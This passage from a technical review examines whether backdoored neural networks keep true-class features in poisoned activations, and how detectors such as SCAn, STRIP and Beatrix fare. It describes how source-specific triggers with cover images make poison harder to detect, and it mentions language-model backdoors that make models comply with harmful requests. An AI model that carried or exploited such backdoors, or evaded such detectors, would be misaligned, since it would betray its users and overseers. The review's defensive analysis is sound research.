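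But the plot has only two dimensions and, like Chen and colleagues' plot, is better evidence that groups are separate than that they are close together. The gap between poisoned and clean images probably accounts for much of the variation in the plot, so a smaller difference between the source classes could easily lie along a third or fourth direction.

Tang and colleagues also found that the trigger dominates less when the attacker adds cover images to make the backdoor source-specific.

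### Later observations of separate clusters

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CSC*, studied how the activations of poisoned samples change over training. They report that these samples form isolated clusters early in training, and that the triggers act as dominant features distinct from those of clean samples. Their defense finds the clusters using features from the first passes through the data, relabels the suspicious samples as an invented extra class, and retrains the final classifier. In tests with twelve attacks on four data sets, it reduced the average attack success rate to nearly zero.

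If the gap came mainly from features of the true class, it should grow as the network learns to distinguish the classes. An isolated cluster early in training is easier to explain by a conspicuous pattern that the network learns quickly. But some class differences are also easy to learn, and the defense's success shows that the clusters exist but not what produces them.

In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns to give matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description with the most similar vector, so it has no fixed list of classes to separate. After an attack called BadCLIP, triggered images became more similar to the target class's description than to their true class's. Yet in a plot of the image vectors, they formed a new cluster instead of joining the target class's clean images, even though BadCLIP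 is designed to reduce the distance between the two groups.

The triggered images probably showed many different objects. If so, their forming a single cluster means that the trigger outweighed the differences between those objects. The plot uses t-SNE, which preserves neighborhoods better than distances, so it can't show how far the triggered images moved or whether they kept some order by true class within the cluster. Sun and colleagues also write that in ordinary classifiers, triggered samples lie close to clean samples of the target class. That contradicts what Chen, Tran, Tang and their co-authors found in such classifiers, and the contrast with CLIP is probably smaller than Sun and colleagues suggest.

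In language models, a trigger can move inputs a long way without giving them a cluster of their own. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful prompt moved its internal representation away from those of other harmful prompts and close to those of harmless ones, the group the attacker wanted it to join. A dominant trigger therefore doesn't always make poisoned inputs easy to separate from the target class. It does so when the network represents the trigger differently from the target's ordinary features, as in the example of the sticker neuron and the digit neuron.

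## The view that the training data decide the mixture

A third view attributes the makeup of a poisoned activation to the labels in the training set, whereas the first two treat it as a general property of backdoors. On this view, the network uses the true class of a triggered input only as far as it must to fit those labels. If every stickered picture is labeled "speed limit", the sticker is enough to predict the label and the network can ignore the sign underneath, but if some stickered pictures keep their correct labels, the prediction has to depend on the sign as well.

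Tang and colleagues come closest to this view. They designed a source-specific backdoor to show that the trigger's dominance depends on how the attacker poisons the data.

### Why a source-specific backdoor needs the true class

Suppose an attacker wants the sticker to turn stop signs into speed limits but to leave yield signs alone. The training set then contains stickered stop signs labeled "speed limit" and, as cover images, stickered yield signs labeled "yield". Let $x_s$ be a stop sign, $x_y$ a yield sign and $\delta$ the sticker. To fit the labels, the network must score "speed limit" above "yield" for the stickered stop sign and below it for the stickered yield sign. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels the constants and leaves

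$$(w_t - w_y)^\top\big(h(x_s+\delta) - h(x_y+\delta)\big) > 0$$

Both pictures have the same sticker, so the difference between their activations must come from the signs. Some source residue must therefore reach the penultimate layer. With a source-agnostic backdoor, both pictures would have the label "speed limit", and the network could fit them with identical activations.

But the condition compares stickered stop signs with stickered yield signs. It doesn't constrain how far stickered stop signs must lie from genuine speed-limit signs, and since those two groups have the same label, their activations could coincide. Labels can therefore force source-class features into the activations without forcing the poisoned inputs away from the target class.

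A network can also fit the labels without a special feature for "sticker on a stop sign". Suppose a clean stop sign scores 6 for "stop", a clean yield sign scores 6 for "yield", and both score 0 for every other class. Suppose also that the sticker lowers the stop score by 12 and raises the speed-limit score by 3 on every picture. The stickered stop sign then scores −6 for "stop", 0 for "yield" and 3 for "speed limit", so the backdoor works. The stickered yield sign scores 6 for "yield" and 3 for "speed limit", so it keeps its correct label. Because the sticker changes the scores of both signs in the same way, the backdoor is source-specific only because the class features are still present when the sticker is added.

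*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, also concludes that a source-specific backdoor must depend on both the trigger and existing class features. But it counts the single-target attack in *BadNets* as source-specific, even though a trigger added to images of one class often works on other classes unless the attacker also adds cover images.

### What cover images change

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of cover images on the GTSRB traffic signs. They kept the poisoned images from one source class at 2% of the training data and varied the number of cover images.

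| Cover images (share of training data) | Triggered source-class images sent to the target | Other triggered images sent to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

With a similar amount of single-source poison and no cover images, the trigger worked on about 60% of images from all classes. Most of the drop therefore comes with the first 0.1% of cover images, which is only about 40 of the roughly 39,000 images in the training set.

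Those 40 or so pictures can't have included all 42 other classes, and a network could have fitted them by memorizing them as exceptions. The trigger would then still have worked on most new pictures from those classes. Instead, the network learned something more general about when to respond to the trigger. The labels required much less than this, which is a problem for a literal reading of the third view. The labels rule out some solutions, and the tendencies of training affect which of the remaining ones the network learns.

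The two rates together are also more informative than a single success rate. A uniformly weaker trigger could explain why fewer yield signs cross into the target class, but it should also have worked less well on stop signs, unless it was stronger than it needed to be on them. The trigger's success on the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% at every level of cover. The outcome must therefore depend on the combination of trigger and class, although the trigger's own contribution could still be the same for every picture, as in the example with invented scores.

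STRIP, an earlier detector, blends a suspect image with randomly chosen clean images and checks whether the network's predictions stay unusually consistent. This works when a trigger can determine the label regardless of the image it appears on. Tang and colleagues found that STRIP, when set to catch 95% of triggered images, falsely flagged 1.8% of clean GTSRB images for source-agnostic backdoors and 75.4% for source-specific ones.

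When the researchers blended each suspect image only with clean images from the source class, the false-positive rate fell to 54.2%. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced it from 21.6% to 11.3%. Blending also fades the sticker, which could weaken the backdoor by itself, but it presumably does so equally whichever clean images are used. The improvement therefore probably comes from preserving more of the source-class features. This is good evidence that those features help activate a source-specific backdoor, though the false-positive rates don't show how much of the activation they make up.

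### More source residue, less separation

Tang and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the activations of images assigned to the target class. The poisoned and clean groups were separate when the model was trained without cover images and overlapped when it was trained with them.

A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that the gap has shrunk, but the results for activation clustering, which uses ten components, also suggest that it has. At a setting that caught 95% of poisoned classes on GTSRB, it falsely flagged none of the clean classes for source-agnostic backdoors and 77.5% of them for source-specific backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 21.1%.

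The activations therefore depended more on the true class in a way that mattered for the prediction, yet the poison was harder to find. This can happen because cover images penalize a strong trigger signal. If the sticker overwhelmed every other feature, the model would classify stickered yield signs as speed limit signs. A weaker trigger component can shrink the gap between poisoned and clean inputs, even if the source residue grows.

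Suppose that, without cover images, the sticker separates stop signs from genuine speed-limit signs by 8 units along one direction, and stop-sign features (the source residue) separate them by 3 units along a perpendicular direction. The total distance is $\sqrt{8^2+3^2}\approx 8.5$, and the residue accounts for 12% of its square. If cover images reduce the sticker's contribution to 2 units and raise the residue's to 4, the total distance falls to about 4.5, and the residue accounts for 80% of its square. The residue has grown in both absolute and relative terms, while the total distance has roughly halved.

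This counts against the claim that source-class features are the main cause of the gap in ordinary backdoors. If they were, we would expect a backdoor that forces the network to use those features to separate at least as well. It doesn't refute the claim, though, because Tang and colleagues infer the greater dependence on the source class from predictions and detector behavior, and they don't compare the size of the source residue in the two kinds of network. An ordinary backdoor might leave just as much residue, in directions that don't affect the label.

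Source features can also be a poor way to recognize poison because the target class has many of the same features. Yang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 samples from source and target classes using a form of cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was lower between the classes than within the target class, but still substantial. They point out that dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs. A poisoned dog labeled "cat" could keep its eye and leg features in full without looking unusual among cats. (Some similarity was inevitable, since the researchers used rectified features, which have no negative values and so can't point in opposite directions.)

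### A second identity inside the target class

Tang and colleagues' own defense, SCAn, treats the overlap as a problem of how one measures distance. It assumes that an activation is the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_k + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_k$ is the same for every member of class $k$, and the variation $\varepsilon$ differs from picture to picture. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. The important assumption is that the variation has the same distribution in every class. People smile in much the same way, so a defender can learn from some people how smiling changes the activations and apply it to others.

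A poisoned target class breaks this pattern because it has two identities, $\mu_1$ for the genuine members and $\mu_2$ for the poison. SCAn looks for the second one as follows. It first uses a small set of clean images to estimate $S_\varepsilon$, the covariance of the variation. Within each class, it then divides the activations into two groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, and computes the direction that best separates them:

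$$v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

SCAn reassigns every activation according to which side of the boundary it falls on, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. It then uses a likelihood-ratio test to measure how much better two identities explain the class than one, and flags classes whose scores are far above the others'.

The factor $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ makes this more sensitive than a plot of the principal components. For example, lighting might spread the activations of every class with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, while the stickered stop signs differ from genuine speed-limit signs by 3 along another direction, where ordinary variation has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The direction with the most variation then reflects lighting, and the two groups overlap along it. SCAn estimates the ordinary variation in each direction from the clean images,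 and relative to that variation the two groups are six standard deviations apart.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, show that SCAn's test statistic reduces to

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned inputs in the class. The score thus depends on the squared distance between the identities, in units of ordinary variation, and on having enough poisoned inputs to estimate the second identity.

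SCAn worked well where activation clustering had failed. At the setting that caught 95% of classes with source-specific poison, it falsely flagged 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Poisoned and clean activations evidently still differed despite the cover images, although the two-component plot didn't show it.

Like the spectral signature, the second identity doesn't show where the gap comes from, because $\mu_2-\mu_1$ includes both the trigger component and the source residue. Comparing $\mu_2$ with the identity of clean stop signs would reveal more about the source residue, but SCAn can flag a class without that comparison. A class can show signs of a second identity even without a trigger. In a face-recognition data set, Tang and colleagues found that classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though still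 well below the poisoned ones.

### How much separation remains

Qi and colleagues reply that source-specific poison remains visibly separate when the network trains with standard data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images such as flips and shifts. They also point out that SCAn's success counts against the idea that the two groups are inseparable.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support an intermediate position. The silhouette score was 0.287 for the source-specific backdoor and 0.474 for an ordinary patch-triggered backdoor, which works on any class. SCAn removed all the source-specific poison, while activation clustering removed an average of 33% over three runs. The source-specific backdoor therefore still produced a gap, though a smaller one than the ordinary backdoor did.

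The type of trigger also seems to matter. An ordinary backdoor whose trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image had a silhouette score of 0.261, slightly below that of the source-specific backdoor, so a low score is not a reliable sign that a network depends heavily on the true class.

Augmentation may not explain why Qi and colleagues saw the groups separate while Tang and colleagues saw them mix. The plots come from different data sets and networks, and Qi and colleagues used t-SNE, which often shows local groups that don't appear in a plot of two principal components. Still, Qi and colleagues' experiments confirm that correctly labeled triggered images can reduce the separation between poisoned and clean inputs.

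Ma and colleagues question the assumptions behind SCAn. A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for about 60% of the features they examined, and the poisoned and clean groups need not have the same covariance. Their own detector, Beatrix, uses the Gram matrix of a layer's features, $G = vv^\top$, which contains the product of every pair of features. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = \mu\mu^\top + S$$

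where $\mu$ is the mean and $S$ the covariance. Two groups with the same mean can therefore still have different Gram matrices if their features vary together in different ways. Beatrix also uses higher powers of the features, which make it more sensitive to large activations.

Ma and colleagues define source-specific backdoors but mostly test other kinds, especially dynamic backdoors, in which each image gets its own trigger. In the version they tested, dynamic backdoors resemble source-specific ones in that the network has to relate the trigger to the rest of the picture, because some training images carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct labels. The poisoned activations again overlap with the clean ones in a two-component projection. On GTSRB, SCAn's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 96.2% for universal triggers to 36.9% for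 dynamic ones. Beatrix scored 91.1% on the dynamic ones.

This gives the third view some support from outside Tang's experiments, since activations again overlap when labels depend on both trigger and content. But the attacker here also trains a trigger generator together with the network, and the network has no single trigger pattern to learn. Either could produce the overlap. Beatrix's success also shows that groups with similar average activations can still differ in how their features vary together, so a small distance between averages doesn't establish that the poisoned inputs' activations have become like those of the target class.

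*BAN* (2024) reports a test closer to Tang's case, on SSDT, an attack that is both source-specific and dynamic. On CIFAR-10, SSDT's backdoor features lay close to benign ones, though it is hard to say how much of this closeness comes from source-specificity because the attack is also dynamic. The other detectors in the comparison failed, but BAN still detected the backdoor because it adds noise to the network's neurons and doesn't depend on a gap between activations.

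The true class may also be easier to detect in an input's path through the layers than in its penultimate-layer activation. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows inputs through the layers and finds that triggered inputs typically travel further, from their original class to the target class, than genuine members of the target class do. A stickered stop sign could therefore start among the stop signs and end up among the speed-limit signs, and that path would reveal its true class even if its final activation did not. But a small sticker leaves most of the image unchanged, so early layers would probably represent the image as a stop sign under any of the three views.

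## Whether training keeps features that the label does not ask for

Even if the early layers represent a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, training might remove that information before the last hidden layer. The source-class view assumes that the information survives, while the trigger view is compatible with either outcome. Few backdoor experiments test this directly, so much of the evidence is by analogy with networks trained on merged or wrong labels without a trigger.

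### The case for erasure

The main theoretical reason to expect erasure is neural collapse, which Papyan and others first reported in 2020. When a classifier keeps training after it has fitted all its labels, the penultimate-layer activations of training inputs with the same label converge toward a single point. If the collapse were complete, stickered stop signs and genuine speed-limit signs would have identical activations in that layer.

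The usual measure of this shrinkage, NC1, compares the scatter within labels with the spread between them. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the activations around their own label's average, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the $C$ label averages. Then

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \tfrac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along directions in which the averages differ. With ten labels, if the averages have a variance of 10 along each of nine directions and the inputs have a variance of 1 around them, NC1 is 0.09. NC1 approaches zero as the collapse proceeds.

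A simplified model shows why this might happen. Suppose the activations could take any value, and training penalized their squared length as well as errors. For an input with label $t$, it would minimize

$$-\log p_t(h) + \lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

With the last layer fixed, this function is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, which depends on the label but not on the picture. Every input labeled "speed limit" would therefore end up at the same point. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result when the last layer trains too and activations can't be negative, provided the penalties are small enough.

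The simplified model leaves out the fact that real networks have to compute activations from pixels. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) takes the data into account and proves that when a certain three-layer network has a small training loss and a small gradient, its activations are approximately collapsed. How closely they collapse depends on how much loss and gradient remain, so the result allows a small source residue.

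Complete collapse would also remove the trigger component. Researchers have found separate clusters in poisoned networks, so collapse in those networks was incomplete. The theory doesn't predict that the source residue disappears before the trigger component.

### Classes that survive merged labels

The activations of inputs that share a label can look like one tight group and still contain finer structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained networks on the five merged labels. These labels did not require a network to distinguish dogs from airplanes. In a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the activations formed five tight groups, but each group contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

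The researchers also measured average squared distances between the original classes in the full activation space. Early in training, the activations grouped by original class, and the merged pairs moved closer together only later. Even at the end, two dogs were closer on average than a dog and an airplane. Dogs and airplanes still formed separate groups in a t-SNE plot after 1,000 passes through the data.

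To test how much class information remained, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used clustering to split each merged group in two, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as high as a network trained on the real labels. This is strong evidence that the information survives, but not that it makes up much of the activation, because the clustering used t-SNE, which can reveal very small gaps if they are consistent.

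NC1 can miss such structure. With five labels, the averages differ along at most four directions, and the pseudoinverse drops the others. A difference between dogs and airplanes along a direction outside those four would not raise NC1, however large it was. The distances show that the merged classes did move closer together here, which a low NC1 alone would not have established.

Similar classes were harder to tell apart. In a network trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes, the activations for bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from those for buses and trains. Classes grouped at random remained much better separated. Under a merged label, poisoned stop signs and yield signs might therefore mix more than clean ones would, since a shared sticker makes them more alike. Architecture also matters, because the original classes stayed distinct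 in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design.

The analogy with backdoors is imperfect. A network must recognize a dog to label it "airplane or dog", so dog features support that label even though it doesn't distinguish dogs from airplanes. When a stop sign with a sticker is labeled "speed limit", its stop-sign features are evidence against that label. The network still needs those features to classify clean stop signs, so training favors keeping them, but not necessarily on images with stickers.

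In another experiment, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. No visible feature distinguishes cats with one label from cats with the other, so the network can only memorize each image's label. At the end of training, the two halves of each class still lay closer to each other than to other classes, although less clearly than before. A trace of the true class therefore remained even though the labels pushed its inputs apart. However, unlike the source features of a poisoned image, cat features still helped the network predict both labels.

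### Collapse in backdoored networks

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, measured collapse in networks that did have backdoors. They added a patch to a fixed share of the images outside the target class and relabeled those images. On GTSRB, more poison meant less collapse:

| Share of images poisoned | NC1 | Inputs whose nearest class average disagrees with the prediction |
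|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.35 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 5.06 | 16.8% |

NC1 rises, as we would expect if poisoned signs kept features of their many source classes, but the trigger alone could also raise it by dividing the target class into two groups. The last column averages over 43 classes, so any one class can contribute at most 2.3%. The figures for 10% and 20% poison are well above that, so some of the disruption lies outside the target class.

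On CIFAR-10, Gu, Javidi and colleagues found no significant difference in NC1 between clean and poisoned networks. They also report weaker collapse on CIFAR-100, but their figures barely differ, at 0.89 without poison, 0.92 with 1% poison and 0.88 with 5%. These results better fit the view that training erases features the label does not ask for. However, NC1 averages over all classes and only partly registers gaps outside the directions between class averages, so it could miss considerable traces of the source class in a single target class.

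Another measurement suggests that the target class in CIFAR-10 may still have contained two groups. Its average activation, measured from the center of all the classes, was shorter than those of the other classes. Averaging two groups that point in different directions has this effect. For example, if half the activations are at (6, 0) and half are at (0, 6), each has length 6, while their average, (3, 3), has length 4.2. But the last layer's weights for the target class were also shorter, so the cause could be something else.

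In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more favorable evidence that these features survive training. They added a patch to 10% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class, relabeled those images as one target class, and estimated the mutual information between inputs and activations in the last hidden layer, which measures how much an activation reveals about which input produced it. The mutual information was higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, and remained higher after the network had begun to compress its activations.

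Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the network encoding both the trigger and the original content. But if every poisoned image has the same patch, the patch can't help distinguish one poisoned image from another, so the extra information must come mostly from their original content. Because the poisoned images came from all the classes, while each clean group came from only one, retaining the true class could add as much as 3.3 bits. Backgrounds and colors could also account for some of the extra information, so the estimate doesn't establish that the network retained the true class.

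Evidence from a different kind of model suggests that training erases features the label does not require. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in language models that reason through continuous vectors instead of words. It reports that scatter within a class fell by a factor of more than 10,000 on two data sets as the attack became effective.

### Wrong labels without a trigger

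A stop sign labeled "speed limit" by mistake has the same conflict between label and content as a poisoned one, but it has no sticker that a network could use to predict the wrong label. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple networks with between 20% and 80% of the labels corrupted. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the true class for 83% to 96% of the mislabeled inputs. They began memorizing the wrong labels around the tenth to twelfth pass, and by the 200th they had learned 96% to 98% of them.

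These figures measure only predictions, so they don't show whether the true-class features disappeared or just lost influence. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports the second possibility in a simplified setting, where each input combines a signal shared by its class with noise unique to that input. The network learns the shared signal first, but later responds more strongly to the noise in mislabeled inputs than to the signal. It can therefore predict the wrong label while still responding to the true-class signal.

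Studies disagree about where mislabeled inputs lie in the penultimate layer. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) gave random labels to 10% of a set of film reviews and trained BERT, a language model, to classify them. The activations of mislabeled reviews often resembled those of their true class more than those of the other class. This is the closest result to what Chen and colleagues expect of poisoned inputs, and the reviews contained no trigger. But the result depends on how fully BERT had learned the wrong labels, because a review it still classified by content would have activations similar to those of its true class.

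Nguyen and colleagues found that memorization moves mislabeled inputs away from their true class. They trained large networks on pairs of classes from four image data sets, with 2.5% to 40% of the labels corrupted. They measured memorization as the distance between mislabeled training images and the average activation of test images from the same true class. In one example, handwritten 1s labeled "0" moved close to the genuine 0s.

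This movement made the activations of correctly labeled test images more scattered. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the network has to separate pictures that look alike, which makes it treat similar pictures less consistently in general. They model this as a limit on how far the mislabeled images can move:

$$\eta\,\lVert u-\mu_s\rVert \le \frac{C_{MD}\,r}{\lVert\mu_t-\mu_s\rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the average activation of the mislabeled images, $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the centers of their true class and their assigned class, $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels, $r$ is the scatter of the correctly labeled images, and $C_{MD}$ is a constant. Moving the mislabeled images farther from their true class requires more scatter, which makes other predictions worse. Training balances this movement against the harm to other predictions, so the mislabeled images may not move all the way to their assigned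 class.

The two studies' results may differ because their activations differ in size. BERT's activation has hundreds of numbers, whereas most of Nguyen and colleagues' networks had only as many penultimate units as classes. With two units and two classes, the activation can hold almost no information about a mislabeled image's true class without affecting the prediction. Distance from the true class also doesn't measure how much of that information was erased, because an image's activation can move far from its true class and still differ from those of genuine members of its new class.

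Other evidence suggests that true-class structure survives somewhere in the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly or fully random labels and then classified test images from the activations of individual layers. For each label, they found the main directions in which its training activations varied, then assigned each test image to the label whose directions best matched its activation. With one exception, this method beat the network's own test accuracy in at least one layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it was up to 2.2 times as accurate as the network.

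The best layer may not be the penultimate one, however. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite earlier work by Stephenson and others suggesting that memorization happens mainly in later layers. Their test images also had no wrong labels for the network to memorize. The results show that some layers can keep class structure when a network learns wrong labels, but they don't show that a mislabeled training image keeps its own true class in the final activation.

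### Individual exceptions and a shared rule

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network can fit a randomly mislabeled picture only by memorizing it. When hundreds of mislabeled pictures carry the same backdoor sticker, the network can instead learn one rule that also works on new pictures. This has two opposing effects on the true-class features that remain in the activations.

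The sticker rule gives the network less need to erase the stop-sign features, because a strong response to the sticker can outweigh them. The network doesn't have to tell two almost identical stop signs apart by their individual details, so it avoids the scatter that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

But the rule linking the trigger to its label also makes true-class features easier to erase. A network could learn to suppress sign features whenever the sticker is present, which would work for every triggered picture. Without a trigger, it would have to learn the suppression separately for each mislabeled image. Whether true-class features survive in mislabeled inputs therefore doesn't show whether they survive in poisoned ones. Comparing both kinds of input in the same network would be more informative.

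In *LS2*, Peng, Yang and colleagues measured each image's margin, which is the score for its training label minus the highest other score, averaged over training. After ten passes through CIFAR-10, poison from six dirty-label attacks generally had lower margins than clean images. Poison from one clean-label attack had similar margins to clean images, and poison from another had higher ones. Peng and colleagues attribute the low margins to the conflict between label and content, as with mislabeled data. The number of poisoned images probably also affects how closely they resemble ordinary labeling errors.

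Peng and colleagues' result seems to contradict reports that networks learn poison quickly, including Liu and colleagues' account of their patch attack. The difference may be due to the amount of poison, since Peng and colleagues poisoned only 0.3% to 1% of the data, while Liu and colleagues poisoned 10%. With only 150 or 500 poisoned examples, the network may take longer to learn the sticker rule, and the true class may dominate for longer. Traces of the true class that are clear early in training could still shrink later.

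### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes how strongly training pushes an input toward its label. It spreads a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability evenly over all the labels. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the input's label and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, networks memorized less with smoothing, so mislabeled images stayed closer to their true class.

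Peng and colleagues tested whether smoothing also helps defenses detect poisoned images. They used an attack by Qi and colleagues that adds only 150 poisoned images and some cover images to CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that three defenses removed. LS2 is Peng and colleagues' method, which gives each image a different amount of smoothing.

| Defense | No smoothing | Standard smoothing | LS2 |
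|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Spectral signature | 0.7 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| SCAn | 11.3 | 13.3 | 72.7 |

The improvement with standard smoothing is surprising, because Peng and colleagues' own analysis predicts little effect. In that analysis, smoothing adds a term to the loss that pushes all inputs with the same label in the same direction, whether or not they are poisoned. Smoothing may leave poisoned images closer to their true class, as it does with mislabeled ones. It may instead tighten the clean group, which would make the gap between clean and poisoned images easier to find even if the gap stayed the same size. The removal rates don't show which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that poisoned images keep more of their true-class features.

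LS2 creates some of the separation itself. After ten passes through the data, it applies more smoothing to images with high margins, so it tends to treat clean and poisoned images differently. In a test without poison, Peng and colleagues randomly divided each CIFAR-10 class in half and used a smoothing rate of 0.1 for one half and 0.7 for the other. The activations of each class split into two visible groups, although both halves had the same true class. Different training targets alone can therefore produce a gap, so the success of LS2 is not evidence that ordinary training preserves features of a poisoned image's true class.

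## Whether the true class can be read from the activation

Studies of merged and mislabeled classes give only indirect evidence about backdoors. A more direct test is to run a trained, backdoored network on stop signs with the trigger sticker and try to recover "stop sign" from the activations. Success would show that the activations still contain information about the true class, but not how much of the activation it accounts for.

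### Subtracting the trigger's average effect

One such test starts with clean pictures $x_i$ and a known trigger $\delta$. At a chosen layer, the trigger-activated change for each picture is

$$d_i = h(x_i+\delta) - h(x_i)$$

where $h$ now stands for the activation at that layer. The experimenter averages these changes over many pictures to get a single vector $\bar d$, subtracts it from the activation of every triggered picture, and lets the remaining layers finish the classification. Because every picture gets the same correction, $\bar d$ can't tell the network which pictures show stop signs and which show yield signs. If the network now labels both correctly, the difference between them must have been in the activations already.

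The corrected activation is

$$h(x_i+\delta) - \bar d = h(x_i) + (d_i - \bar d)$$

If the trigger changed every picture's activation by the same amount, subtracting the average change would restore the clean activation exactly. Otherwise, subtraction leaves an error equal to the difference between the picture's own change and the average change.

*Kill it with FIRE* applies this test to 21 networks, all trained with 10% poison. Seven 18-layer networks and seven 34-layer networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and seven more 18-layer networks were trained on the GTSRB traffic signs. Each group has one network for each of the same seven attacks. BadNets adds a patch, Blended overlays a faint picture, FTrojan alters the image's frequencies, Bpp reduces the number of color levels, WaNet warps the image, and the input-aware attack generates a separate trigger for each image. In Blind, the attacker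 tampers with the code that computes the training loss. The paper estimates $\bar d$ from 100 pictures, each with and without the trigger, after the first convolution and after each of the four blocks of layers that follow it.

Without the correction, all but one of the networks gave the true label to fewer than 10% of triggered images. With the correction applied at the best of the five depths, most classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. The largest shortfall was for the input-aware attack on GTSRB, where accuracy was 84.1% on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones. The paper states that over half of the networks came within 1% of their clean accuracy, but in its table only ten of the 21 did. One of those ten is the Blind network on GTSRB, which had failed to train properly and classified only 57.3% of clean images correctly.

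### Why success in an early layer proves little

These results use whichever depth worked best, and for several attacks that was the first. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, write the Blended trigger as

$$\pi(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the overlaid picture and $\alpha$ is a small number. The first convolution is a linear operation, so correcting its output has the same effect as correcting the image itself. Subtracting the average change turns the triggered image into $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average clean image. The overlay has gone, and what remains is a slightly faded version of the original.

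In the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, subtraction at this depth recovered the true label for 92.97% of images with the Blended trigger, compared with 93.57% accuracy on clean images. Because subtraction gave the later layers what was in effect a clean image, this result does not show whether those layers would erase all information about the true class if the trigger were left in place.

### What survives the last block

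The output of the last block is the closest of the five depths to the penultimate activation, because usually only an averaging step and the final linear layer come after that block in such a network. The table gives the percentage of triggered images whose true label *Kill it with FIRE* recovered at this depth, with accuracy on clean images in parentheses.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, 34 layers | GTSRB, 18 layers |
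|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.6 (91.8) | 84.5 (92.5) | 73.6 (96.1) |
| Blended | 50.6 (93.6) | 53.8 (94.0) | 25.7 (97.1) |
| Blind | 4.3 (80.2) | 1.5 (89.4) | 48.5 (57.3) |
| Bpp | 66.6 (91.0) | 59.3 (92.2) | 33.6 (96.8) |
| FTrojan | 38.9 (93.6) | 59.2 (93.6) | 9.7 (98.1) |
| Input-aware | 88.1 (91.3) | 88.5 (91.6) | 84.1 (97.5) |
| WaNet | 60.0 (91.2) | 58.7 (90.2) | 48.5 (96.8) |

No network comes within a percentage point of its clean accuracy at this depth, but the relevant baseline is the accuracy it would have if its activations held no information about the true class. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks with FTrojan, uncorrected accuracy was 0%, so the triggered test images evidently included none from the target class. The other nine classes are of equal size, so a network without that information would be right at most about 11% of the time.

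Twelve of the 14 CIFAR-10 networks scored between 39% and 89%, so a good deal of information about the true class survives almost to the end of those networks. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that a poisoned network still recognizes the source class when the trigger is present. They also claim that the activation stays close to the source class, but the result doesn't support this, because subtraction works equally well however long $\bar d$ is. A trigger that moved every stop sign by the same vector would pass the test perfectly, even if that vector were a hundred times longer than the distance between classes.

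The result also covers only triggered test images. The activations of poisoned training images may contain less information about the true class, because training pushes those images directly toward the target label.

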